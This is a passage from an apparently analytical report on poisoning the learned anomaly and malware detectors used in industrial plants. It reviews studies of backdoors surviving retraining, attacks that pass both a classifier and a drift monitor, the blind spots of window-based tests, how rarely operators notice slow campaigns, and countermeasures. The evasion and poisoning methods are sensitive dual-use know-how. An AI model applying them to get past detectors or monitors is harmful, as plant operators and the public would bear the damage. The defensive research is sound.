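Each time the plant rebuilds the detector from an archive that still holds the poison, the new detector learns the poison again. Li and colleagues found that backdoors planted during full training usually outlasted those planted during fine-tuning. If this carries over to industrial detectors, rebuilding from a poisoned archive could restore a backdoor that months of updates had almost erased, though the study did not test this.

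Training on everything at once has an advantage against crude poison. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, corrupted the images of one task out of five. The damage spread to earlier and later tasks when the network learned the tasks in sequence, but performance on the other classes did not suffer when it learned them all together. Their attacker aimed to cause general damage, so the result may not apply to poison meant to hide one later attack.

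The interval between retrainings matters whichever method the plant uses, because the poison keeps its full strength until the next retraining. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared retraining at regular intervals with retraining only after a drift alarm. Retraining after an alarm was only slightly less accurate than retraining at regular intervals, and much better than never retraining. It saves work, but it would leave any poison untouched until an alarm occurred.

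Repairing the poisoned model directly is not a reliable substitute. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) reports that common defences failed completely to remove backdoors from neural intrusion detectors. Pruning, which removes parts of a model, did work on two simpler kinds of model, decision trees and random forests.

### No measured lifetime for a plant

None of these studies follows a poisoned detector through months of retraining in an industrial process that drifts. Their counts come from images and video, and they measure updates rather than days. Kaur and colleagues' median of 464 rounds would be about 15 months at one retraining a day, or almost nine years at one a week. Neither conversion means much for a plant, because the participants reused the same videos in every round, while a plant would bring in new readings.

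The type of detector is a further obstacle. Li and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues studied classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of every class. An industrial autoencoder learns only to reproduce normal readings, and no part of its training is meant to increase the residual on the planned attack. It would forget the poison only as a side effect of fitting clean data. Poison could therefore last longer in an autoencoder than in a classifier, but clean data does not directly contradict a backdoor with an artificial trigger either, and many such backdoors fade.

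An experiment using existing methods could settle much of this. Researchers would poison a detector until it accepted a planned attack, then stop poisoning it and keep retraining it on plant data in chronological order. They would test the attack after every update. An unpoisoned detector, retrained the same way, would show how often the attack passes without any poison. Repeating the test with the clean data shuffled would remove the gradual drift without changing the amount of clean data, which would separate the effect of drift from that of retraining.

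## Whether drift monitors catch poison or let it in

In the industrial experiments, the plant retrained its detector only on data that had raised no alert. Teams that maintain malware detectors often do nearly the opposite. They look for the new files that least resemble the training data, because the current model is most likely to misjudge those, then have an analyst label them and train the next model on them.

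A drift monitor, which is a second model or statistical test that runs alongside the detector, finds such files by scoring how far new data are from the detector's training data. A team can use the score to reject the detector's verdict and quarantine the file, choose what an analyst inspects, select training data, or decide when to retrain. Quarantine and inspection hinder an attacker. But if the team also uses the score to select training data, the most unusual samples are the most likely to be used to train the next model, and poisoned samples are often unusual.

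### How teams retrain malware detectors

Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) write in *Trident* that active learning is the main response to drift in malware. Analysts label a small, selected part of the new data, and the team retrains the classifier on it. On Bodmas, a collection of timestamped Windows programs, a standard classifier with monthly updates found 95.8% of the malware over the following year, compared with 93.6% without updates.

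*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) uses a protocol typical of recent research. Each month the detector scores the new Android apps, and the 400 it is least confident about receive labels, as if from an analyst. The dataset averages about 4,700 apps a month, so roughly one in twelve gets a label.

This selection can multiply an attacker's influence. Suppose 6,200 new files arrive in a month, 50 of them poisoned, and the team trains on the 500 most unusual. If those 500 include all 50 poisoned files, the attacker supplies 0.8% of the new files but 10% of the new training data. In the centroid model, that would raise the ceiling on the attacker's progress from about 0.008 radii to 0.11. The increase is this large only if the update uses the selected files alone, as Herzog and colleagues' own detector does. Adding them to a large archive reduces the poisoned share.

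Labelling is expensive, and *SEED* (2026) notes that a small budget limits how well a detector can adapt. *ADAPT* (2025) tries to avoid this cost by letting the model label new data itself, which removes the analyst's check. In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) tested DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updates itself on its own labels, under ordinary drift with no attacker. It held up for most of two years, but in the last four months its wrong labels led to worse models and then to more wrong labels.

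### Two ways to score a file

CADE, a monitor that Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, designed for security data, measures the distance from the centre of each known class. An autoencoder first compresses every file into a short list of numbers. Its training minimises, on average over files and pairs of files,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ[(1 − y)d² + y × max(0, m − d)²]

The first term is the error in reconstructing file x as x̂. In the second, d is the distance between two compressed files, and y is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 otherwise. Training therefore pulls files of the same class together and pushes files of different classes at least m apart. λ weights the second term against the reconstruction error.

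For a new file at distance d from the centre of a class, the anomaly score is

|d − median distance in the class| / MAD

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of those distances, multiplied by a constant. If the median distance is 10 and the MAD is 2, a file at distance 18 scores 4, which is above the usual cut-off of 3.5. (A file at distance 2, much closer to the centre than most, gets the same score.) CADE computes the score for every class and keeps the lowest, so a file counts as drifting only if it fits no class.

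Yang, Guo and colleagues built CADE mainly to find new malware families. Trained on 10 families and tested on 160 unseen ones, it reached an F1 score of 0.95. A harmless program that an attacker has altered slightly is a different problem, because it still belongs to a known class.

Transcendent, the monitor that Barbero and colleagues propose, compares a new file with the training files of each class. The p-value for a class is the share of its training files that are at least as unusual for that class as the new file. Credibility is the p-value for the class the detector predicted, and confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. Low credibility or low confidence suggests drift. For example, if the detector predicts malware and the p-values are 0.40 for malware and 0.05 for harmless software, credibility is 0.40 and confidence is 0.95.

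Transcendent, a monitor that rejects a detector's doubtful verdicts, was tested on Android apps from 2014 to 2019, with nobody trying to deceive it. The detector alone became worse than random guessing in less than a year. With Transcendent, the F1 score on the remaining apps stayed above 0.8 for two years. The monitor rejected about 26 apps a day, well below the 80 a day that an earlier study estimated a team could label. Two of Transcendent's three versions rejected only apps that the detector had misjudged.

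### An attack on classifier and monitor together

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on malware drift monitors. They know of no earlier ones. They paired a small neural classifier with either CADE or Transcendent, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier classified the malware as harmless and the monitor did not select it for an analyst to inspect.

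The analyst usually inspects the 500 most drifted files each month, which is 8% of the month's files in Bodmas and 12% in Androzoo, a collection of Android apps. For Transcendent, the study ranks files from lowest to highest by credibility multiplied by confidence (0.38 in the example above).

The attacker knows 10% of the original training files, trains substitute models on them, and uses these models to compute one change to apply to every piece of malware. The change may only increase feature values, because removing content could break the program. In Bodmas, only 17 of 2,381 features can change safely. In Androzoo, where each of 16,978 features is either present or absent, the attacker may add at most 500. The attacker designs the change either to make the substitute classifier label malware as harmless or to move malware towards the centre of the harmless class in a substitute autoencoder.

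To poison the models, the attacker makes the same change to harmless programs and supplies them through a file-sharing service the defender uses. The analyst correctly labels them as harmless. The defender then adds the most drifted programs to the old training data and rebuilds both models from scratch. The change is a backdoor trigger, which the attacker hopes the new models will associate with harmless software.

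The success rates were high for the classifier alone. Each range in the table covers three substitute models. The poisoned tests added 1,000 samples in Bodmas or 4,000 in Androzoo.

| Data and largest change allowed | Malware passing the classifier, no poison | Malware passing the classifier, with poison |
|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 78–79% | 74–86% |
| Bodmas, 1 on the same scale | 96–100% | 91–100% |
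| Androzoo, 50 features | 71–72% | 87–88% |
| Androzoo, 500 features | 95–99% | over 99% |

Poison clearly helped with the small change in Androzoo, where it raised the share of malware that passed the classifier by about 15 percentage points. With the largest changes, the malware passed almost every time without any poison. The tests that vary the amount of poison all use these largest changes, so they give little evidence of how much poison an attacker would need. In Bodmas, 87% to 100% of the malware passed with 100 poisoned samples, no more than without poison.

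### When more poison works less well

Combined success could fall as the number of poisoned samples increased, both for CADE and for Transcendent when it used an autoencoder. This is surprising because one might expect each additional sample to make the trigger more familiar to the monitor.

Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to the reconstruction term in the autoencoder's training, which requires the autoencoder to keep the poisoned files distinguishable from one another. There is little room to do this near the harmless centre, so the autoencoder moves files with the trigger further out, where the monitor is more likely to select them. The problem is worse when the monitor compresses each file to 8 numbers than when it uses 128.

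The next table gives the average anomaly score of files with the trigger, measured against the harmless class. In each cell, the left value is for the least poison (100 samples in Bodmas, 500 in Androzoo) and the right value is for the most (1,000 in Bodmas, 4,000 in Androzoo).

| Data and size of the monitor's representation | Change aimed at the classifier | Change aimed at a 128-number autoencoder | Change aimed at an 8-number autoencoder |
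|---|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, 8 numbers | 705 → 724 | 386 → 635 | 504 → 1,016 |
| Bodmas, 128 numbers | 2.5 → 1.9 | 3.7 → 1.9 | 15.2 → 14.6 |
| Androzoo, 8 numbers | 31 → 27 | 63 → 78 | 61 → 71 |
| Androzoo, 128 numbers | 25 → 32 | 59 → 91 | 57 → 92 |

The score rose in eight of the twelve comparisons. It fell in all three for the larger monitor on Bodmas, so more poison does not always expose an attacker. (The scores don't compare directly with the cut-off of 3.5, because Yang, Lie and Papernot give a formula that divides by the median distance instead of the MAD.)

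Results for the classifier and the monitor differed most on Androzoo. Poison aimed at an autoencoder got more than 99% of the malware past the classifier. But when the malware also had to pass a CADE monitor that represented each file with 8 numbers, this poison did much worse than poison aimed at the classifier. The autoencoder attack, designed to bring files close to the harmless centre, had crowded that region.

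The same conflict appeared without poison. Larger changes were better at fooling the classifier, but beyond a certain size they made files look unlike anything in the training data, so CADE selected more of those files. Transcendent was easier to pass with large changes because it measures distance from the boundary between the classes, so a strange file far over on the harmless side looks safe. It was even easier to pass when it used the classifier's own internal layer, which separates the two classes less than CADE's autoencoder does.

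CADE checks whether a file fits any class, but not whether that class is the one the classifier chose. Malware that the classifier labels harmless can therefore pass as familiar because it still looks like ordinary malware. Comparing the classifier's label with the nearest class in CADE would expose the disagreement, but the study does not test this.

### One retraining, with the poison already selected

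The study covers a single retraining. It doesn't show whether a monitor would follow an attacker over several months, as the PCA detector did when chaff increased week by week. It also doesn't show how the backdoor would fade under later clean updates.

It also does not measure how much poison the monitor would let in. Yang, Lie and Papernot assume that every sample added at the retraining comes from the attacker, so poisoned files never compete with naturally unusual ones for selection. In the largest Androzoo test, selection hardly mattered, because 4,000 of the 4,095 harmless apps known to the attacker enter the training set.

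The assumption also ignores how long the poisoning would take. If the 500 files that an analyst inspects each month were the only additions to the training set, an attacker would need eight months to add 4,000 poisoned samples even if every file were poisoned, but could add 100 in one month.

Some detectors may be immune to this kind of trigger. Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets, a detector whose malware score cannot fall when someone adds content to an app. In their tests, an attacker altered malware before it entered the monthly retraining, and none of it evaded MalSets over 30 months. Because the guarantee comes from the model's structure, it should also hold after training on poisoned data. If so, a trigger that only adds features cannot hide malware that the detector would otherwise catch. However, poison could still lower the malware's score even without the trigger, and the tests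 did not include altered harmless apps.

### Malicious and natural drift

A monitor that detects a change still has to distinguish an attack from a change that the detector should learn. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, call these adversarial drift and valid drift. Adversarial drift can make a system adapt when nothing has really changed, or slow its adaptation when something has. It can also waste the labelling budget. With a fixed quota of 500 inspections, each poisoned sample an analyst inspects takes a place that real malware might have filled, even if the analyst correctly recognises the poison.

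One study tested five standard drift monitors on twelve data streams, half of them artificial. One type of attack mislabeled 5% to 25% of the samples. The other inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 samples each, so that the false data formed a coherent pattern. Classifiers that relied on the monitors still worked acceptably with 5% or 10% of labels wrong, but many approached random guessing as the share rose. The coherent groups did more damage, and enough of them made classifiers worse than random guessing, whichever standard monitor they used. One hundred groups contain 25,000 samples, only 2.5% of a stream of one million.

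Korycki and Krawczyk's own monitor, a neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data while giving less weight to suspicious samples, held up much better against both attacks. But the wrong labels were random, closer to ordinary noise than to the carefully designed poison they describe. Korycki and Krawczyk also assume that valid drift becomes increasingly common, while attacks tend to come periodically and affect a small part of the data. A patient attacker would break that assumption by making the false data progress steadily, as wear does. *Learn to Adapt* (2022), which tested a later drift monitor on network intrusion data, raises the possibility that an attacker could target the monitor itself.

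### What a slow change leaves for a test to find

Most drift monitors compare two windows of data, such as this week and last week. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) work out exactly which changes such a comparison misses, assuming unlimited data. If two neighbouring windows of equal length slide forward together, the comparison misses any change that repeats with a period equal to that length, because both windows always have the same average. If the reference window keeps growing instead, the comparison misses only changes that happen before it begins.

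Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network's pressure readings. Their monitor flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly found the leak when it used one-week windows. The longer window removed the false alarms because it cannot detect a weekly cycle, so it would also miss tampering that repeated every week. Combining windows of different lengths reduces this problem, though adding the one-day window here would bring back the weekend alarms. Tests that examine each signal separately also miss changes in how signals move together, such as a tank level that contradicts the flow meter.

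A slow, steady change is not in the blind spot of sliding windows. It escapes because real data are noisy. Suppose a reading shifts by s a day, its noise has standard deviation σ, and the monitor takes n independent readings a day. For two neighbouring windows of w days each, the difference between their averages, measured in standard errors, is

s × w × √(wn/2) / σ

Suppose readings are hourly and the attacker shifts them each day by 1% of the noise's standard deviation. The means of two consecutive one-week windows then differ by 0.6 standard errors, which nobody would notice, but with four-week windows the difference is 5.1, which is hard to miss. If the attacker halves the daily shift, windows need to be only 59% longer to produce the same difference. In this simple model, slowness alone does not hide an attack from a monitor with long enough windows. Readings in a plant are rarely independent,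 however, so the true figures would be lower.

The longer windows also pick up every worn pump, change of season and new product. They show that the data have changed, not why. There is a strict limit on what any test can do about this using the same data. For a given record, let V be the total variation distance between an attack and natural drift, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of possible records. Then

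detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ V

If an attacker imitates wear so closely that V is 0.05, a test that raises false alarms in 1% of natural cases can detect at most 6% of attacks. A longer record usually increases V, because small differences accumulate. If the imitation is perfect, V is zero and more data of the same kind will not help.

### Evidence from outside the data

Only evidence that the attacker has not shaped can raise that limit. A file's behaviour is one source of such evidence. Saul and colleagues ran programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what they do, and had a language model write detection rules from the records. Their system, Trident, combines these rules with a conventional classifier and the language model's own verdict. It reached an average F1 score of 0.982 on a year of Bodmas files without retraining, compared with 0.978 for a classifier updated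 monthly. If a detector works for a year without new training data, an attacker has no new data to poison during that year. Trident's score may be optimistic, since the programs date from 2020 or earlier and the language model, Gemini 3, may have learned about some of them from later reports.

A plant can use its own records in a similar way. Suppose the reported level of a tank falls slowly over three months. If production switched to a product that needs less water, the schedule should show when, and the flow meters should show the effect. If a filter was clogging, the readings should return to normal after a technician replaces it. A seasonal fall should also appear in the same months of earlier years and in other tanks exposed to the same conditions. A fall that appears in one sensor and matches none of these records is worth investigating. However, records are often incomplete, and an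 attacker who knows the maintenance plan could time the tampering to match it.

An independent measurement is a stronger test. Someone can measure the tank by hand, or compare the reported level with the water that has flowed in and out. If the measurement agrees with the sensor, the tank really is lower, and the detector should probably learn the new level. If it disagrees, the sensor's readings are false and should stay out of the training set, whether the cause is an ageing sensor or an attacker. Identifying the cause takes further evidence, such as a calibration test or a replacement sensor. The check fails if the second measurement passes through equipment that the attacker also controls, which could include every sensor at the same location in the attacks that Kravchik and colleagues consider.

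## Whether operators notice a long campaign

An independent measurement exposes a false reading only if somebody takes it and believes the result. The argument that people discover long campaigns depends on staff doing this, or at least seeing something odd on a screen. Kravchik and colleagues offer no data showing that staff do either. Studies of alarms, instrument failures and computer intrusions give some idea of how much people notice, though none was designed to study poisoning.

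### A daily chance of discovery

Suppose staff have the same chance p of noticing the tampering every day. A campaign of T days then stays hidden with probability

(1 − p)^T

For illustration, if operators have a chance p = 2% of noticing a campaign each day, it has a 55% chance of staying hidden for 30 days and a 16% chance for 90. With p = 0.2%, the chance is 84% for 90 days and 48% for a year. Time gives operators useful protection only in the first case, so the claim that longer campaigns are riskier for the attacker means little until someone measures p.

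When plants differ in p, the average daily chance of discovering a campaign that is still running falls over time, even though p stays constant at each plant. Suppose p is 2% at half of a group of plants and 0.2% at the other half. On the first day of a campaign, the average chance of discovery is 1.1%. After 90 days, the plants with the higher p have found most of their campaigns, so 84% of those still running are at plants with the lower p, and the average daily chance has dropped to 0.5%.

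Within one plant, p may fall as operators get used to a slow change, such as a tank running slightly lower every week, and come to regard it as normal, much as the detector does. But p can also jump, for example when a laboratory finds the product out of specification or an engineer finds that a tank's level no longer matches its recorded inflow and outflow. A poisoning sample that shuts the plant down too early would also bring in investigators. Such events depend on how large the falsification is or when a check is due, and hardly at all on how many days the campaign has gone unnoticed.

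If a technician calibrates a sensor once a year, on a date the attacker cannot predict, the visit has a 25% chance of falling within a 90-day campaign. But the attackers in the chemical plant simulation falsified a sensor for only a few hours at a time. If the readings are false for 5% of the campaign, the technician has about a 1.2% chance of testing the sensor while they are false. The technician might still find physical tampering, because the attacker whom Kravchik and colleagues describe may have replaced the sensor with a malicious one or interfered with its cable.

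### What operators can see

Alarms, current values and trend curves reach the operator through the PLC, so they repeat the sensor's false reading. Signals from other sensors can still contradict it, as can a redundant sensor that the attacker does not control. Laboratory samples do not depend on the sensor, but they reveal only tampering that changes the product. During a maintenance visit, a person can observe the tank directly.

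Alarms with fixed limits may help more than the poisoning experiments suggest, because Kravchik and colleagues count only the learned detector's alerts. In SWaT attacks 7 and 32, the false level is above the mark for a dangerously full tank, and in attack 36 it is below the mark for a dangerously empty one. Plants normally set alarms at such marks, and retraining the detector does not change those alarms. The operator would then get an alarm, and checking the tank would show that the reading was false. An attacker can avoid the alarm by keeping the false reading between the limits, but would probably get a slower or weaker physical effect.

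### Alarm load

Operators busy with alarms have less time to study trends. EEMUA 191, guidance from an association of industrial equipment users, recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes during steady operation, and no more than ten in the ten minutes after a major upset. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) compared these limits with records from 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals, mainly in North America.

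The average was 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, or about 330 a day. About a third of the consoles met the recommendation for steady operation, but none met the recommendation for upsets, and 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. Reising and Montgomery estimate that an operator needs about a minute per alarm during a burst. At that rate, the average load takes less than a quarter of an operator's time, while 100 alarms in ten minutes are ten times what one person can handle. So an operator would have time to look at a slow trend on an ordinary day, but not during a burst.

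These records are more than twenty years old, and the companies supplied more data from their better consoles. The problem persisted in 2016, when the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* warned that meeting EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten. Emerson, which sells control systems, gives a typical target of fewer than 288 alarms a day per operator and recommends action above 432.

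Operators also do not respond correctly to every alarm. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, a page for practising engineers, repeats a rule that limits how much a plant may rely on alarms. If a plant claims that an alarm and its operator together fail less than once in every ten times they are needed, it must treat them as a safety-related system, which has stricter design requirements.

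A learned detector adds its own alerts to operators' load, so engineers have to limit its false alarms. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors under such a limit. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that makes one decision a minute raises between one and two false alerts a day. On a simulated chemical process, the classical detectors had a perfect detection rate for six of seven moderate disturbances. On data from a real sodium test facility, detection rates fell unevenly, and neural detectors did worst. Operators at a real plant may therefore get less help from a detector than simulator results suggest, even if nobody has poisoned it.

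A careful poisoning campaign raises no alarm, so its discovery depends more on how often operators notice trouble before an alarm sounds. PTQ (2025), a trade journal for refiners, reprints results from a study of operator displays at NOVA Chemicals. Operators detected abnormal situations before any alarm 10% of the time with traditional displays and 48% with advanced ones. If those rates applied independently to every poisoning sample, operators would discover a four-sample campaign 34% of the time with traditional displays and 93% with advanced ones.

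The real rates for poisoning are probably lower, because the disturbances in the study were presumably large enough to cause an alarm eventually, whereas an attacker keeps each sample small enough to avoid one. Still, if better screens can make early detection almost five times as common, p depends on the control room as well as on the attack.

### Slow changes and silent failures

Pilots who monitor an autopilot have a similar job to plant operators, and researchers have studied them for longer. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews the experiments. In one, 24 pilots in a flight simulator took 3.6 to 15.8 seconds to respond when the nose suddenly pitched down, but 12.7 to 263 seconds when the attitude indicator, which shows how the aircraft is tilted, drifted slowly.

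A slow change can be easier to notice than a failure with no visible effect at first. In another experiment, pilots missed 5 of 216 autopilot failures in which the aircraft drifted off by a quarter of a degree per second, but 39 of 216 in which the autopilot stopped working, which at first gave them nothing to see. A poisoned detector is similar because it fails by not raising an alert, and until the attack comes, not raising that alert is correct.

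Trust in a reliable system can make its failures harder to notice. Gawron cites a study in which people detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the task by hand, but less than 40% when they monitored an automated system doing it. They also detected fewer failures of the automation when it was more reliable. But the evidence is mixed. In a study of landings, 15 professional pilots missed failures only on the axis they were controlling by hand. One explanation is that manual control helps when it provides extra clues and leaves enough attention to use them. In a plant, automatic controllers make most of the adjustments, so operators get few of those clues.

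The reference point people compare a reading with may matter more than how slowly the reading changes. *An experimental analysis of human monitoring behavior in multivariable failure detection tasks* describes tests in which people watched several fluctuating displays for a steady upward or downward trend. The size of the deviation when they responded pointed to "a constant detection strategy", which suggests they waited for a certain amount of evidence rather than reacting to how fast the reading changed.

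Suppose an operator notices a reading once it differs from some reference by 10% of its range. If the reference is fixed, such as a line on the screen, the operator will notice any shift that reaches 10%, however slowly the attacker makes it. If the reference is the operator's memory of the past 30 days, a shift of 0.3% a day goes unnoticed because it adds up to only 9% in that time. An attacker could then move the reading by half its range over 167 days without being noticed.

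*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that people need time to notice a degraded system. Sixty people inspected phone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. During training, the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Its accuracy then either stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked its individual answers and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

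The table gives the chance that an average participant had pressed the button by a given trial, calculated from the statistical model that Tan and colleagues fitted.

| Drop in accuracy | Aid starting at 75%: after 20, 60 and 100 trials | Aid starting at 90%: after 20, 60 and 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2%, 14%, 31% | 1%, 4%, 9% |
| 5 points | 5%, 40%, 68% | 3%, 28%, 55% |
| 10 points | 14%, 73%, 91% | 14%, 79%, 94% |

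Participants detected drops better with more time. A 5-point drop in the better aid was barely noticeable after 20 trials, but more than half of participants would have reported it by the end. Some of this increase came from people growing suspicious even without a drop, since 31% would eventually have reported the weaker aid when nothing had changed. But the gap between the rates of correct and false reports also widened, so participants were not merely guessing more often. They took longer to suspect small drops in the better aid, which is consistent with the studies of pilots.

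The decline in accuracy was much easier to notice in the experiment than it would be in a plant. Participants knew that the aid might get worse, and they could see its mistakes. A poisoned detector makes no visible mistakes until the final attack, and operators do not routinely check whether a quiet detector should have raised an alert. The aid's accuracy also dropped once and stayed down, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice a drop spread over months.

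Operators' attention also fades within a single shift. A volume from the National Academies Press describes experiments by Mackworth in which people watched a simulated radar display. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. The operator who takes over at a shift change is rested but may not have seen the earlier readings.

### From noticing to acting

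Gawron describes dividing the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. To stop a poisoning campaign, staff have to notice that a reading is odd, work out that it is false, and either restore the sensor or keep its data out of the training set. If each of these three steps had an independent 50% chance of happening, staff would stop one campaign in eight.

A small experiment at a nuclear control room simulator illustrates the gap between seeing a problem and identifying it. In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) gave a crew of two licensed operators a series of accidents over several days. In some, coolant was escaping from the reactor while manipulated instruments showed normal values. The crew kept the core cool in every scenario. According to slides by Adams (2019), the plant's automatic systems sometimes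 acted before the operators did.

The operators noticed contradictions. In a few scenarios they remarked that something was wrong with the instruments, and once they joked that "it could be a cyber-attack". But they explained that their job was to follow procedures and keep the plant safe, and that diagnosis came later. They tried to work out what was happening on the first day of tests, then went back to following the procedures, as they would at work.

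One crew of two is far too small a sample to estimate how often operators notice false readings, and a real shift would have had more people. The accidents also developed quickly, unlike a poisoning campaign. Still, the operators' account of their job suggests that they may not investigate a suspicious reading as long as the plant is safe. Lee, Lee and Seong (2021) also conclude that the emergency procedures of nuclear plants are inadequate against deliberate manipulation of process data.

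Operators are most likely to mistake a slow campaign for a worn sensor. A technician who replaces or recalibrates the sensor may end the campaign without suspecting an attacker. But the false readings stay in the historian and can still enter the next training set unless someone tells the engineer who maintains the detector.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Companies that investigate computer intrusions publish dwell times, the time from a break-in to its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a worldwide median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 days in the previous report. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that sells such investigations, draws on more than 500,000 hours of casework. It attributes the rise largely to a group of intruders who stay much longer, often in network-edge devices that lack the usual monitoring. Dwell times differ widely between criminals, who want a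 quick result, and spies and malicious insiders, who want to remain. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), another security company's summary, gives dwell times of up to four months in espionage cases.

If the daily chance of discovery, p, is constant, a median of 14 days implies p = 4.8%. Only about one intruder in 100 would then last 90 days, and about one in 400 would last four months. The split that Mandiant describes does not fit a single p for all intruders. An attacker who prepares to damage a plant is presumably more like the patient group, so the overall median is a poor guide to how long that attacker would go unnoticed.

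Surveys of industrial companies report faster discovery. In the SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), 22% of organisations reported a cybersecurity incident in the past year, and respondents detected 49% of incidents within 24 hours. SANS, which sells security training, surveyed more than 330 professionals, so the detection figure probably comes from only about 70 of them.

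SecurityWeek's *Organizations Faster at Detecting OT Incidents, but Response Still Lacking* (2024) reports that roughly 60% of that year's respondents said they could detect a compromise in less than 24 hours. The 49% refers to actual incidents, not to what respondents said they could do, so the lower figure does not show that detection got worse.

Only 10% of respondents to the 2025 survey had full visibility at the level of supervisory control, where operators watch and direct the process, according to Dragos (2025), which sells monitoring for industrial networks. About half had detection designed for industrial systems, but its coverage dropped sharply at the levels closer to the physical process, where the sensor attacker works.

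None of these figures measures how long an attacker poisons data. Dwell time is counted from the break-in, which may come long before the first false reading. Many intruders also reveal themselves, for instance by demanding a ransom, and others leave malicious files or unusual logins for security staff to find. When someone falsifies a sensor from outside the protected network, the only evidence may be the false readings, which can look plausible.

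Dwell times also leave out every campaign that nobody found. In a hypothetical set of 100 campaigns, each lasts 90 days and leaves no trace if nobody has noticed it by then. If staff have a 2% chance of discovering each active campaign per day, they find about 84 of them, with a median time to discovery of 27 days. If the daily chance is 0.2%, they find only about 16, but the median rises only to 43 days. Median dwell time can therefore be fairly short even when staff miss most campaigns.

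The final attack may reveal the campaign by making a tank overflow or a unit shut down. Investigators can then search the historian for earlier tampering. If they blame a faulty sensor instead, surveys of cyber incidents will not include the campaign.

### Stuxnet and Google's classifiers

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of physical tampering hidden behind false readings. It took control of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. Adams and colleagues recount that it also took over the control room displays and imitated normal operation, so that operators would see no reason to intervene. Attackers can therefore plan to deceive operators as well as tamper with machines.

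Stuxnet offers no evidence of how long poisoning lasts, because it did not involve a learned detector. It could also show operators one thing while the equipment did another, which the sensor attacker in the industrial experiments cannot do. Controllers react to that attacker's false readings, which would have given operators more to notice than they had at the Iranian facility.

Attackers have tried to poison deployed classifiers. Drawing on his work at Google, Elie Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that model skewing was the most common form of data poisoning he and his colleagues observed. In model skewing, attackers pollute the training data to shift the boundary between what a classifier accepts and what it rejects.

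His account is old, but it shows that poisoning was already a practical problem in 2018. It gives no rate of discovery, because he could describe only the attempts Google had recognised. Google also had specialist staff looking for such attacks. Malware analysts have at least a monthly queue of suspicious files to inspect, but a plant operator has none when every poisoned reading passes as normal.

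## What this means for running a detector in a plant

A slow poisoning campaign that passes as normal gives operators little to notice, so a plant has to build protection into the detector and its retraining. Some measures force the attacker to supply more poison, while others give staff more time to find it or limit the damage if they don't. Each measure has a drawback, usually lower accuracy, more work for staff or slower adaptation to real changes.

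### Changes to the detector

The simplest of the three countermeasures Kravchik and colleagues tested is a lower alert threshold. Most of their experiments used a threshold of 0.2, but on SWaT they could lower it to 0.05 without false alarms. When they tried to hide SWaT attack 7, lower thresholds required more poisoning samples, and at low enough thresholds the poisoning failed.

A lower threshold makes each of the attacker's steps smaller and increases the total distance to cover. If the target in the centroid model is three radii from the centre and the radius is cut to a quarter, the same reduction as from 0.2 to 0.05, the target is then 12 of the new radii away. With a fading window of 1,000 points, the attacker needs 11,000 poisoned points instead of 2,000. But the SWaT recording covers only eleven days, and in a plant that runs for months, ordinary drift could exceed such a small margin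 and cause constant false alarms.

Longer sequences also made most of the water attacks harder to hide, but they slightly weakened the detector. The average F1 score over all the SWaT attacks was 0.846 for single readings and between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40.

Part of the benefit of longer sequences may depend on checking every new sample. When Kravchik and colleagues added poison made for short sequences all at once, it usually worked on longer ones. A plant that trains on unchecked data might therefore gain little from longer sequences.

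The third countermeasure runs two detectors, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and raises an alert if either finds an anomaly. The attacker then needs poison that works on both. The table gives the number of samples needed for attacks of two sizes.

| Detector | Attack of 0.4 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Sequences of 22 | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

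At one sample a week, 62 samples take more than a year. But the test used only artificial signals and the interpolation method, and the poisoning still succeeded in both cases. Kravchik and colleagues conclude that none of the three countermeasures weakened detection much, but for the pair of detectors they report only the number of samples. Two detectors can also raise twice as many false alarms as one. If each has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and makes one decision a minute, the pair could raise almost three false alarms a day.

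The limit on the detector's output, which Kravchik and colleagues also recommend as protection, works however long the campaign lasts. A narrower output range protects more but leaves less room for drift, and it does not protect against false readings within the normal range.

### Contaminated archives

These tests assume that poison arrives step by step through a sensor. Someone who can write to the historian could instead put a finished attack straight into the stored data, and the detector would learn it as normal at the next retraining. Because the attack needs only one retraining, drift has no time to weaken the poison and operators have no long campaign to notice.

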